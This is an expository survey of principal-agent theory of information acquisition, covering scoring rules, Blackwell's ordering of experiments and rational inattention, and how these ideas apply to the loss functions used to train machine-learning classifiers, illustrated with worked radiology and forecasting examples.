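# Incentives to Acquire Information: Principal-Agent Theory and the Training of Machine Learning Models

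## What does it mean to pay an agent to find something out?

The economics of information acquisition studies what happens when someone who needs to know something pays someone else to find it out. Economists call the party who wants the answer and sets the reward the principal, and the party who looks for the answer the agent. An investor who buys stock picks is a principal, and so is a football club that sends a scout to watch a young player. Finding things out takes time and effort, which the principal usually cannot observe, so the payment rule has to give the agent a reason to do the work. Since 2022 a group of economists has applied this theory to machine learning, treating the trained model as the agent. Their most surprising result concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found in two applications that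 a classifier trained with errors weighted by how much they matter to its users did worse, by that same weighting, than a classifier trained without the weights and adjusted afterwards.

Suppose a hospital pays an outside radiologist to read chest X-rays for pneumonia. It needs him because it cannot check a reading on the day it arrives. Some weeks later, the course of the illness usually shows whether the patient had pneumonia. The hospital can therefore base the fee on what the radiologist reported and what turned out to be true, but not on how carefully he looked or what he privately concluded, because it can observe neither.

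The radiologist's reward must make him look at the image hard enough to learn something, and then report, or act on, what he learned. With a flat fee per reading, he has no reason to lie but also none to look. If the hospital instead pays a bonus for each case of pneumonia he reports that is later confirmed, with no deduction for false alarms, he will report pneumonia for every patient. Since his report then doesn't depend on the image, he has no reason to look at it.

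Work on this problem goes back to the 1980s. Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, studied an executive who must first exert effort to learn how profitable various projects are and then pick the best one. Lambert showed that the executive and the principal will not always agree on which project is best, and that this disagreement can lead to too much or too little investment in risky projects. Economists now call the whole literature "delegated expertise," after the title of Demski and Sappington's 1987 paper. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, made both purposes of the reward explicit. His planner hires a forecaster who can sharpen a forecast at a constant cost per unit of precision. The planner can verify neither the cost nor the precision, and she wants truthful reports and the right amount of learning at the lowest total expense. In Gromb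 and Martimort's *The Organization of Delegated Expertise*, the principal can also base the reward on other experts' recommendations, paying an expert when either these or the facts confirm his own.

### States, beliefs and what a test does to them

Economists call the unknown fact the state, which here is either pneumonia or no pneumonia. The radiologist's prior is the probability he gives to pneumonia before he looks at the image, and his posterior is the probability he gives to it afterwards.

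Suppose that half of the patients have pneumonia, so the prior is 0.5, and that a careful reading is correct for 90 percent of the sick and 90 percent of the healthy. Out of 100 patients, 50 are sick, and the reading is positive for 45 of them and negative for 5. Of the 50 healthy patients, 5 get a positive reading and 45 a negative one. Of the 50 positive readings, 45 are for patients who have pneumonia, so the posterior after a positive reading is 0.9. By the same count, the posterior after a negative reading is 0.1. Each result occurs half the time, so the average posterior is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which equals the prior.

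For every test and every prior, the posteriors must average to the prior. If the radiologist expected, before looking, that the image would on average raise his estimate, he should already have raised it. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) places no other limit on what its agent may learn. He can choose any set of posteriors, with any frequencies, that average to the prior. With a prior of 0.5, he may choose 0.1 and 0.9 in equal shares, put in more effort to reach 0 and 1, or make no effort and stay at 0.5. He cannot choose a test that leaves him at either 0.6 or 0.9, since no mixture of those two numbers averages to 0.5.

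An information structure is a way of learning, described by the posteriors it produces and how often it produces each. The description leaves out everything else about the test, such as whether the radiologist used a better screen or took longer, because those details don't affect decisions. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that two tests with the same distribution of posteriors lead every decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule to the same decisions.

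Information has value when it changes what someone does. Suppose the hospital must treat the patient or send him home, and a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The hospital is right half the time if it acts on the prior alone and 90 percent of the time if it uses the reading. The value of information is the expected gain from acting on the posteriors instead of the prior, which here is 0.4. This value depends on the stakes. If sending a sick patient home is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy one, the hospital should treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 0.01. It will then treat whether the reading puts that probability at 0.1 or 0.9, so the reading has no value.

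### When one test is better than another

Although the worth of a test depends heavily on the stakes, for some pairs of tests we can call one more informative than the other without naming a decision. The statistician David Blackwell gave the standard account in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which test A is more informative than test B if, in every decision problem, someone with A can do at least as well as they could with B. Blackwell related this to a condition that doesn't mention decisions, namely that B is A with noise added. Economists call such a noisy copy a garbling.

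Suppose a clerk copies out the radiologist's results from the hospital's test and flips one in four of them at random. A positive result on the clerk's sheet was positive in the original three times in four, so the posterior after it is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the posterior after a negative result is 0.3. The noise pulls both posteriors toward the prior. Someone with only the sheet cannot undo the flips, but anyone with the original results can flip some at random as the clerk did, and so is never worse off than a reader of the sheet.

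The converse is harder to prove. It states that if A is at least as good as B for every decision, then B must be a garbling of A. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951 and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for tests with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

Many pairs of tests have no ranking. Suppose a second test never misses a case of pneumonia but raises a false alarm for two healthy patients in three. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0 for one patient in six and 0.6 for the other five. A hospital that minds both errors equally prefers the original reading, which is right 90 percent of the time, against about 67 percent for the second test. A hospital that will send nobody home unless the risk is below 1 percent prefers the second test, because only that test ever puts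 a patient's risk below 1 percent. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so "learned more" has no clear meaning here until somebody states the stakes, although it does for pairs that can be ranked.

### What learning costs

Better tests cost the agent more, and the theory needs some way to put a number on the cost. Whitmeyer and Zhang use a common form in which the cost of an information structure is

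C = κ × (the average of c over the posteriors),

where c is zero at the prior and rises ever more steeply as the posterior moves away from it, and κ sets how expensive learning is in general. The most familiar version measures cost by the fall in Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For two states, entropy in bits is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The clerk's version of the test, with posteriors 0.3 and 0.7, removes 0.12 bits of uncertainty. The original, with 0.1 and 0.9, removes 0.53 bits, and a perfect test would remove the whole bit. Going from 50 to 70 percent correct is cheap on this scale. Going from 90 to 100 percent uses almost half of the total.

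An agent with such a cost has to decide how much to learn. Rational inattention, which studies this decision, began with *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003). That paper supposes that a person's actions can depend on what he observes only through a channel of limited capacity, in the engineering sense. Most later versions replace the fixed limit with a cost of information. In the formulation that *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews, the agent chooses what to pay attention to, then chooses an action based on the resulting beliefs, to maximize his expected reward minus the cost of the information. He can choose a signal of any form if he bears its cost, whereas older models offered him a short menu of signals.

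For the radiologist the sum is short. Let him earn R for each correct call and let each bit of information cost him λ in effort. With a prior of 0.5 he picks posteriors p and 1 − p to make R·p − λ(1 − H(p)) as large as possible, and the best choice satisfies

log₂(p / (1 − p)) = R / λ.

He settles on the 0.1 and 0.9 of the running example when R is about 3.17 times λ. If the hospital halves the fee, he looks less closely and ends at 0.25 and 0.75. If it doubles the fee, he ends at about 0.012 and 0.988. He makes fewer mistakes as the fee rises, but no finite fee makes him certain.

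Maćkowiak and colleagues note that an agent with a strong enough prior may consider only one action. In this example, the fee that leads the radiologist to posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 produces no learning if fewer than one patient in ten has pneumonia. The radiologist then does best to write "no pneumonia" every time without opening the images. A fee for being right therefore gives the radiologist no reason to look for rare diseases. Economists have studied scoring rules, or payments for stated probabilities, that keep some reward for learning in such cases.

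### Machine learning in the same terms

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, and returns a probability for each possible class. The class corresponds to the state. To build a classifier, a designer collects examples whose class she already knows and chooses a loss function, which assigns a penalty to a prediction given the true class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. If the patient has pneumonia, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.105 when the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.9, 0.693 when it gave 0.5, and 2.303 when it gave 0.1.

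Cross-entropy is closely related to the measure of information above. A model that predicted 0.5 for every patient in the running example would have an average loss of 0.693. A model that told patients apart as well as the careful reading does, and predicted 0.1 or 0.9 accordingly, would have an average loss of 0.325. The difference of 0.368 is the same 0.53 bits converted to nats.

Training then proceeds by gradient descent. The model has many adjustable parameters. The training program computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss on a batch of examples, shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Because the loss function determines the size and direction of every step, Autor and colleagues argue that it shapes what the model learns as well as what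 it finally predicts.

A model can do well on its training data by memorizing them, so designers measure its performance on test data, a separate sample from the same population. Much of the evidence on pneumonia comes from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with labels for fourteen diseases. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) puts the share with pneumonia at 1.27 percent, a prior far below 0.5. With this prior, a reading that was right for 90 percent of cases with pneumonia and 90 percent of those without it would give a posterior probability of pneumonia of about 0.10 after a positive result and 0.001 after a negative one.

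A model's predictions are calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen a share p of the time. For example, nine in ten of the X-rays it scores at 0.9 show pneumonia. Calibration doesn't measure how much a model has learned. A program that assigned 0.0127 to every image in the collection, the share that show pneumonia, would be perfectly calibrated but useless to a doctor. If a model is informative but badly calibrated, the designer can often correct its probabilities after training without teaching it anything new.

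Applying the economic theory to machine learning relies on a formal similarity between fees and losses. The radiologist's fee depends on his report and the true state, just as the model's loss depends on its prediction and the true class.

| In the theory | Hospital and radiologist | Designer and model |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The hospital | The designer |
| Agent | The radiologist | The model under training |
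| State | Pneumonia or not | The class |
| Prior | Share of patients with pneumonia | Share of examples in the class |
| Report | The reading | The prediction |
| Payment rule | Fee, given reading and outcome | Loss with the sign reversed |
| Information cost | Time and effort | No obvious counterpart |

Caplin and colleagues test the analogy between an algorithm and an agent. They model the algorithm as an agent that starts from a prior, receives a signal, forms a posterior and chooses the prediction with the smallest expected loss. Autor and colleagues add that a loss function, like a reward, has to motivate both learning how to classify and choosing how to classify. They also stress that this is an "as if" description, since a network need not contain anything resembling a prior or a posterior.

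The last row of the table is hard to apply to software. A radiologist stops looking because he is tired or has other patients, but neither reason applies to a model. Caplin and colleagues instead use a "pseudo-cost", the learning cost that a model behaves as if it had. They infer it from how the model's predictions change when the loss function changes. The pseudo-cost need not match electricity, running time or any other real expense, and experiments must determine whether trained models behave consistently enough to have one.

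## How does a payment rule create a reason to learn?

A fee for each correct call gives the radiologist no reason to look for a rare disease. The hospital could instead ask him for the probability of disease and pay him by a scoring rule, a formula that sets his payment based on his report and the patient's true condition. A scoring rule is proper if he can never expect to earn more by misreporting his belief. Any proper rule gives a radiologist who has already looked no reason to misreport, but proper rules differ greatly in how much they reward him for looking.

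### From honest reports to the value of information

Let y be 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not, and let S(r, y) be the payment for reporting a probability r. A radiologist who believes the probability is q and reports r expects to earn

q × S(r, 1) + (1 − q) × S(r, 0).

For any one report, the graph of this amount against q is a straight line. A radiologist with belief q wants the report whose line is highest at q. Let G(q) be that line's height at q. Because G is the maximum of these straight lines, it is convex, meaning it can bend upward but never downward.

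The construction also works in the other direction. Take any convex function G and set

S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r) × (y − r),

where G′(r) is the slope of G at r. (At a kink, any slope between those on the two sides will do.) A report of r now selects the line that touches G at r. All of these lines lie on or below G, and the line for an honest report touches G at the radiologist's actual belief, so no other report can earn him more. A scoring rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex G, which is then the agent's expected payment from honest reports. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, trace the result to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, call it the Savage representation.

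The same function gives the reward for learning. Without looking, the radiologist can report his prior and expect G(prior). If he looks, he will end at one of several posteriors and expect the value of G there. What he gains by looking is

value of information = (average of G over the posteriors) − G(prior).

The posteriors average to the prior, so if G is a straight line over the range they cover, the two terms are equal and he gains nothing. If G is smooth and the test moves beliefs only a little, the gain is about half the curvature of G at the prior times the variance of the posteriors. The radiologist looks if the gain is larger than the cost of his effort. The gain is the value of the information to him under the hospital's payment rule. Its value to the hospital depends on what the hospital will do with the answer, and can be very different.

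### Kinks and curves

The quadratic rule pays 1 − (y − r)². A radiologist with belief q who reports honestly expects to receive 1 − q(1 − q). In the running example, this is 0.75 at the prior of 0.5 and 0.91 at either posterior, 0.1 or 0.9, so he expects to gain 0.16 by looking. Under this rule, the expected gain always equals the variance of the posteriors.

Now suppose the hospital pays 1 if the report is on the correct side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The radiologist expects q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, so G is shaped like a V with its kink at 0.5. He expects 0.5 without looking and 0.9 after looking, a gain of 0.4. If the largest possible fee is $100, the quadratic rule gets him to look only if the effort costs him less than $16, while the kinked rule works up to $40.

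The kinked rule does well here because the prior happens to be at the kink. Suppose instead that the radiologist works on a ward where four patients in five have pneumonia, so the prior is 0.8, and that a test moves his probability of pneumonia to 0.6 or 1 with equal chances. Both posteriors are above 0.5, so he will say "pneumonia" whatever he finds. His expected payment is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 with the test and 0.8 without it, so the rule pays him nothing for learning. The quadratic rule still pays him 0.88 − 0.84 = 0.04 more, on average, if he takes the test.

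The hospital can fix this by moving the kink to the prior. It could pay 1 for a correct "no pneumonia", 0.25 for a correct "pneumonia" and nothing for a mistake. At the prior belief of 0.8, either answer earns the radiologist 0.2 on average. If the test moves his belief to 0.6, he will say "no pneumonia" and expect 0.4. If it moves his belief to 1, he will say "pneumonia" and receive 0.25. His average with the test is 0.325, compared with 0.2 without it. This gain of 0.125 is about three times the gain under the quadratic rule.

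Li and colleagues prove that no rule does better under their assumptions. Their agent has one test, which he can take or leave. The payment he actually receives must lie between 0 and 1, and the principal wants his gain from the test to be as large as possible, so that he takes it at the widest range of costs. The best G is then a V with its kink at the prior μ, and the gain is

(average amount by which the posterior exceeds μ, counting shortfalls as zero) / (the larger of μ and 1 − μ).

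To place the kink, the principal needs to know the prior but nothing else about the test. If her estimate of the prior is off by some amount, the gain falls by at most three times that amount.

| Prior and posteriors | Gain: pay for a correct guess | Gain: quadratic rule | Gain: kink at the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5; then 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 0.8; then 0.6 or 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
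| 0.0127; then 0.001 or 0.10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The last row applies the careful reading of the running example to the ChestX-ray14 collection. Moving the kink to the prior means paying 1 for a correct "pneumonia" and only about 0.013 for a correct all-clear. The reward for careful reading is then roughly ten times what it is under the quadratic rule, but still only 1 percent of the largest fee. Even a perfect reading would gain only 0.0127. The formula implies that no rule with payments between 0 and 1 can make the gain larger than the probability of the less likely state. A hospital that wants someone to look hard for a rare disease has to raise the maximum fee, because changing the shape of the rule isn't enough.

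For a principal who doesn't know the prior, the quadratic rule is a reasonable but weak fallback. Li and colleagues show that when the best possible gain is c, the gain under the quadratic rule can be as low as c², as in the running example, where the two gains are 0.4 and 0.16. The shortfall is proportionally worst for weak tests. If a test moves the radiologist from 0.5 to only 0.49 or 0.51, his gain is 0.01 under the best rule and 0.0001 under the quadratic rule. However, no rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic rule is within a factor of 32 of the best available guarantee, though this bound is loose.

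The V-shaped rule also has a drawback. It makes the same payments for every report on one side of the kink, so a radiologist who believes 0.9 loses nothing by saying 0.7. Li and colleagues point out that the principal can mix in a small amount of a strictly proper rule, which pays more on average for the honest report than for any other. This gives the radiologist a weak reason to report exactly, with almost no reduction in the reward for effort.

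### Many questions at once

Li and colleagues had in mind a class where students grade each other's homework. The teacher already has the correct marks and wants to give students a reason to read the homework carefully. For each item on a grading sheet, the student states the probability that the homework meets it. The obvious method is to score the student's answer on each item and average the scores.

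Suppose there are ten items with even odds on each, and a careful reading has a one in ten chance of settling any given item. Under the best rule for a single item, the student gains 0.5 if the reading settles it. If the teacher averages the scores over all ten items, the student's expected gain from reading is 0.05. The teacher could instead score only the item with the highest expected payment according to the student's report. The student then gains 0.5 whenever the reading settles at least one item, which happens 65 percent of the time, so the expected gain is 0.33. With a hundred items, each with a one in a hundred chance of being settled, the expected gain is 0.005 under averaging and 0.32 when only one item is scored.

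Scoring the best item gives at least an eighth of the largest possible gain for any distribution of the student's beliefs, provided the student reports a separate probability or mean for each item. Averaging can fall short by a factor proportional to the number of items. The best-item rule rewards students for spotting unusual mistakes, because a surprising report that proves correct earns the most.

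The setting and the aim both matter here. One reading covers all the items, so the student can't save effort by working on only one. For settings where the agent can work on each question separately, Li and colleagues cite follow-up work by Hartline and coauthors in which a good rule requires several correct predictions instead of one. The teacher also has no use for the student's answers, whereas a hospital may need a radiologist's probabilities for fourteen diseases. If the radiologist's fee depends on only one of those probabilities, the radiologist has little reason to report the other thirteen carefully.

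### When the agent chooses how much to learn

Most experts can do more than take or leave a single test. Osband's forecaster predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and pays a constant cost k for each unit of precision, where precision is one divided by the variance of his error. Suppose his pay falls by b for each unit of squared error. With precision h he expects to lose b/h in pay and to spend kh on effort, and the total is smallest at

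h = √(b / k).

Doubling the forecaster's precision requires making his pay four times as sensitive to errors. Wu (2024), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, describes Osband's optimal contract as a quadratic penalty on the forecast error plus a linear term for the error in the initial belief. Li and colleagues note that Osband limited the contracts he considered in ways that lead to the quadratic form, so his result doesn't show that quadratic rules are best in general. Osband also found that when the planner doesn't know how skilled forecasters are, letting them reveal their skill through their choice of contract tends to help much less than making them compete.

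The formula for h contains k, which the planner cannot observe. Clemen (2002), in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, concluded that a principal needs substantial knowledge of an expert's costs to design a strictly proper rule that leads the expert to gather the amount of information she wants. For example, if each bit of information costs the radiologist twice what the hospital assumed, a fee meant to bring him to a posterior of 0.9 brings him only to 0.75. Clemen suggests that this favors keeping experts on staff over hiring outside consultants, presumably because an employer learns what the work costs its experts.

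Wu derives a very different contract for a similar forecaster, in which the principal pays her whole budget if the forecast is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. Wu proves that such a cutoff payment gets the highest possible precision for every cost function if the distribution of the forecaster's errors meets a mild condition. The normal, Laplace, logistic and uniform distributions all meet it. If the condition fails, no cutoff payment is best for some cost function. Since the agent receives either the whole budget or nothing, the result holds whatever his attitude to risk.

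If errors are normal and the cost of precision rises ever more steeply, the best cutoff is one standard deviation of the forecaster's error. If he wins whenever his error is below d, a little more precision raises his chance of winning by an amount proportional to d × φ(dh′), where h′ is one divided by the standard deviation of his error and φ is the normal density. This amount is largest when d = 1/h′. If the principal can get forecasts with a standard error of two degrees, she should pay for errors of up to two degrees, and the forecaster will win 68 percent of the time. Extra work would raise his chance of winning less if the band were much narrower, because he would usually lose anyway, or much wider, because he would usually win without it.

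Osband and Wu differ mainly in what they count as a cost. Osband's planner minimizes the sum of her losses from bad forecasts and her payments to the forecaster. Wu's principal cares only about precision and has a fixed budget with no other use, as a government agency might, so she has no reason to withhold money from a forecaster whose forecast is close.

### Learning in small steps

A forecaster who collects evidence a piece at a time must repeatedly decide whether to continue. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies this decision with a biased coin. An expert must state the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow. He starts out regarding every bias as equally likely, and today he can flip the coin as often as he likes at a cost of c per flip. The paper's practical example is someone who pays crowd workers, one at a time,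 to say which of two advertisements they would click.

After n flips, one more flip changes the expert's belief p by an amount with variance of about p(1 − p)/n². By the rule for small tests, his gain is about G″(p) × p(1 − p)/(2n²), where G″ is the curvature. He stops when this falls to c, so the number of flips is about

n = √( p(1 − p) × G″(p) / (2c) ).

His error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, and therefore proportional to the fourth root of c. To halve the error, the principal would have to pay sixteen times as much or find an expert whose flips cost a sixteenth as much. Neyman and colleagues prove that these approximations become exact as c goes to zero, and that an expert who plans ahead flips only slightly more often than one who considers a single flip at a time.

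They then rank scoring rules by an index, the average over all biases of

( p(1 − p) / G″(p) )^(1/4),

with every rule scaled to pay an expert who knows the coin perfectly the same amount on average, and an expert who never flips nothing. A lower index means a smaller error. Exactly one rule has the lowest index, and it is neither of the familiar ones. The practical difference is small, though. By this formula the index is about 0.253 for the best rule, 0.260 for the logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and 0.279 for the quadratic rule. When flips are cheap, the average error is therefore about 3 percent above the minimum under the logarithmic rule and about 11 percent above it under the quadratic one.

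A V-shaped rule does badly in this setting because it gives the expert the strongest reason to take one test but almost no reason to take the hundredth. After seven heads in eight flips, his belief is 0.8, and the next flip will move it to 0.82 or 0.73. Both values are above the kink at 0.5, so that flip doesn't raise his expected payment, and he has little reason to refine his estimate once he is confident that the coin favors heads.

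Chen and Yu study a principal who knows only that the agent's test belongs to some set. She chooses the rule that maximizes the smallest gain across the tests in that set. If the set contains a single test, the best G is again a V with its kink at the prior. If the set is a finite list of tests, linear programming can find a best rule quickly, and the resulting G consists of straight pieces and can have several kinks.

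Smooth rules are best in the limit where the agent may face ever weaker tests. Suppose a weak test could arise at any belief, and all such tests move beliefs by at least the same small amount. The smallest gain then occurs where G curves least. Since G must stay between 0 and 1, it cannot curve strongly everywhere, so the best choice is to spread the curvature evenly, which gives the quadratic rule. A coin flip, however, moves a belief near 0 or 1 much less than a belief near 0.5. After the same number of flips, the quadratic rule's reward for another flip is about thirteen times smaller at 0.98 than at 0.5. To keep the reward equal, the curvature must grow in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which gives the logarithmic rule. With its sign reversed, this rule is the cross-entropy loss used in machine learning.

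Neyman and colleagues minimize the expert's average error for a given average payment, while Chen and Yu maximize the reward for the next flip at the belief where that reward is smallest, so they reach different payment rules for the same coin.

Chen and Yu also limit payments less strictly. They require only that an honest agent's expected payment lie between 0 and 1, so a single payment can be a large fine. On the ward with a prior of 0.8, their V-shaped rule pays the radiologist 1 for any correct call but charges him 4 if he says "pneumonia" and is wrong. His gain from the test is 0.625, five times his gain under Li and colleagues' rule. The logarithmic rule also needs fines. With Chen and Yu's scaling, it fines the radiologist 2.3 if he reports a probability of 0.1 and the patient has pneumonia, and the fine grows without limit as the report approaches zero. If the hospital cannot collect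 fines (economists call this limited liability), it cannot use either rule in this form.

### When time itself is informative

An analyst who checks a company's accounts before a takeover learns something even when he finds no problems. Suppose the company is unsound with probability 0.5, and each week of work has a one in five chance of finding proof if it is unsound and no chance if it is sound. After five weeks without proof, the probability that the company is unsound has fallen to about 0.25. The payment rule with its kink at 0.5, which best rewarded the first week's search, is no longer the best one for the sixth. The principal might therefore want to change the rewards over time and ask for reports along the way.

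Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, work out when this helps. Their principal sees neither the analyst's work nor what he finds, and she wants him to keep searching for as long as possible. At most one piece of evidence can arrive, and his reward must lie between 0 and 1. She cannot encourage him by raising the rewards over time, because he could stop working, wait and then claim the larger reward. She can lower them instead. If a verdict of "sound" earns a smaller reward in later weeks, the analyst has more reason to go on searching then, but he also expects less from a long search and so has less reason to begin one.

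They prove that in three cases a single report at the end, paid by a fixed scoring rule, gets as much work as any contract. In the first, finding nothing is uninformative, so beliefs don't drift. In the second, any evidence that turns up settles the question. In the third, only one kind of evidence can turn up. The analyst in the example fits the second and third cases, so the principal needs no report from him until he has finished. The fixed rule need not have its kink at the prior, since it has to work for all the beliefs he passes through, and it may have to pay something even for a wrong prediction.

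Rewards that change over time can do better than a fixed rule when the evidence is inconclusive and can point either way. An analyst who finds nothing for weeks may then come across a reassuring document, which moves his belief in the direction it was already drifting. The search must also be long enough for the drift to matter. Li and Libgober find that with only two periods, a principal can get as much work with a fixed rule as with changing rewards.

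## When can a principal buy the information she wants, and at what cost?

A principal who knows how to make an agent look for an answer still has to decide whether the answer is worth the payment. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 to the hospital and a wrong one is worth nothing. With a prior of 0.5, the hospital expects 5 if it decides without a reading. The careful reading in the running example is right 90 percent of the time, which raises the expected value to 9, and it costs the radiologist 3 in effort. Since 9 − 3 = 6 is more than 5, the reading increases the combined payoff of the hospital and the radiologist.

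### Selling the project

The simplest way to get the reading is to sell the radiologist the project. He owes the hospital a fixed fee and receives the whole value of the decision, 10 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Because the fee is fixed, it doesn't affect his choice. Before the fee, he expects 9 − 3 = 6 if he looks and 5 if he doesn't, so he looks, as the hospital would if it could do the reading itself at his cost. If he has no better use for his time, the hospital can charge a fee of 6 and keep the whole surplus.

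The sale also works when the radiologist chooses how closely to look. If each bit of information costs him 5.65, which makes the careful reading cost 3, he stops when he is right 77 percent of the time, because further accuracy would cost him more than it earns. The hospital would stop at the same point if it bore the cost of the effort itself. It needs to know his cost only to set the fee.

An agent who receives all the benefits of learning and bears all its costs will choose what the principal would have chosen, which is the economic case for giving an agent the principal's objective. But the terms are harsh, because with a fee of 6, the radiologist gains 4 on each correct call and loses 6 on each wrong one.

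### When the agent cannot pay

Suppose the hospital cannot collect money from the radiologist, so every payment must be zero or more. It offers him a bonus b for each correct call. He expects 0.5b from guessing and 0.9b − 3 from the careful reading, so he looks only if

0.9b − 3 ≥ 0.5b, or b ≥ 7.5.

With a bonus of 7.5, his expected pay is 6.75, more than twice the cost of his effort. The hospital keeps 9 − 6.75 = 2.25. It would have 5 if it hired nobody, so it prefers to stay uninformed even though the reading is worth more than his effort costs.

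The hospital cannot get the reading for less with any other set of non-negative payments. The radiologist can earn 3.75 by guessing, so the hospital must pay him at least 3.75 more than his costs to do the reading, an excess that economists call a rent. The reading is efficient whenever a correct decision is worth more than 7.5, but a hospital that cannot impose fines will buy it only if a correct decision is worth about 16.9 or more.

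A bonus of 7.5 is the same as a three-quarters share in the decision. Such partial sales are common in the theoretical literature. In Clark and Reggiani's *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021), the agent both learns and decides, and the contract pays him according to his decision and the state. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's summary of the main result, any contract that cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other combines a share of output, a payment that depends only on the state, and a distortion of the agent's incentives.

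### Working backward from the desired beliefs

Whitmeyer and Zhang ask whether a principal can get an agent to acquire exactly the information she wants and report it honestly when she can base payments only on the agent's report and the state.

Every contract gives the agent a decision problem. His possible actions are the reports he can make, and the contract sets the payoff of each report in each state. He therefore behaves like the decision maker in a rational inattention model.

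The principal can start from the posteriors she wants and work backward to the payments. Let κc(x) be the agent's cost of ending at posterior x. For each posterior r that she wants, she offers a report with the payment

t(r, y) = κ × [c(r) + c′(r) × (y − r)] + k,

where y is 1 or 0 depending on the state and k is a constant. This is the formula for a proper scoring rule, with the agent's own cost curve in place of G and only a few permitted reports. Apart from k, the expected payment from report r is therefore a straight line that touches the cost curve at r and lies below it everywhere else. The agent's payment minus his cost is therefore k at each posterior the principal wants and less than k at any other, so he learns what she wants and reports it honestly.

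The method works for any posteriors short of certainty, and the principal never needs more distinct reports than there are states. If the agent is risk-neutral and can pay fines, she sets k equal to what he could earn elsewhere. She then expects to pay his learning cost plus those outside earnings, the same amount she would pay if she could watch him learn (the first best).

If information costs a radiologist λ per bit, the contract that leads him to posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 pays him 0.85λ for a correct call and fines him 2.32λ for a wrong one. His expected payment is 0.53λ, exactly his cost. The difference between the two outcomes is 3.17λ, which equals the simple fee for correct calls that led him to the same posteriors.

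Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that what the principal wants the agent to learn determines how much more she must pay for one report than for another in each state. She can choose only a base payment for each state, which the agent receives whatever he reports. Changing the base payment doesn't affect what the agent learns, because he cannot change how likely each state is. A radiologist, for example, cannot change how many patients are sick.

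### An agent who can leave after learning

The base payments matter when the agent can leave with what he has learned. Suppose an investor can gain 20 by buying a sound company, lose 10 by buying an unsound one, or do nothing. If the company is equally likely to be sound or unsound, she expects to gain 5 from buying. If an analyst runs the careful test at a cost of 3 and she buys only after a good result, she expects to gain 8.5, or 5.5 after subtracting the cost of the test.

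The investor sells him the project for 5.5, payable when he reports. After a bad result the project is worthless to him, so he leaves without paying. After a good result it is worth 17, and he pays. He expects to earn 0.5 × (17 − 5.5) − 3 = 2.75, and she expects to receive 2.75 instead of 5.5.

A contract that pays the analyst 4 for a correct verdict and fines him 6 for a wrong one solves the problem. After either result he expects a payment of 3, so he has no reason to leave. The investor gets her 5.5 only because the payments no longer follow her profits. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that when the agent can leave after learning, selling the project fails to reach the first best in almost every decision problem.

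An agent may also change what he learns because he can leave. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's own example, which we can also describe as an analyst's assessment of a company, the prior that it is sound is 0.6. The principal wants posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75, the analyst's cost is twice the squared distance from the prior, and he can earn 0.65 elsewhere. These payments would lead him to the right posteriors if he had to stay:

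| Verdict and truth | Original payment | Adjusted payment |
|---|---|---|
| Says sound, is sound | 1 | 0.845 |
| Says sound, is unsound | 0.0125 | 0.245 |
| Says unsound, is unsound | 1.0125 | 1.245 |
| Says unsound, is sound | 0 | −0.155 |

Under the original payments, the analyst expects 0.65 after costs if he does as he is told. He can get 0.662 by aiming for posteriors of 0.52 and 0.77, reporting "sound" after the higher one and leaving after the lower one. The principal would then get no report about two times in three. The adjusted payments are lower in the sound state and higher in the unsound state. Within each state, the differences in pay between reports stay the same, and so does the analyst's average pay, but he now expects exactly 0.65 after either verdict and gains nothing by leaving.

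An employer who pays for output has less freedom to make this adjustment, because workers influence how much they produce. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that in the standard model of hidden effort, a worker's right to leave after seeing his output acts like limited liability and gives him a rent. They also note that scouts often work under loose agreements, and quote a baseball scout who had only a verbal promise of $5,000 for each new player his team drafted or signed.

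### What limited liability adds

The adjusted contract includes a small fine. If the principal cannot collect fines and the agent has poor alternatives, the best she can do is to set the lowest payment in each state to zero. For a radiologist with a prior of 0.5 and no outside earnings, this means a bonus for correct calls and nothing for wrong ones. In multiples of his cost per bit, λ, the amounts are:

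| Share of calls correct | Cost of learning | Bonus for a correct call | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 1.22 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 3.17 | 2.85 | 2.32 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 6.63 | 6.56 | 5.64 |

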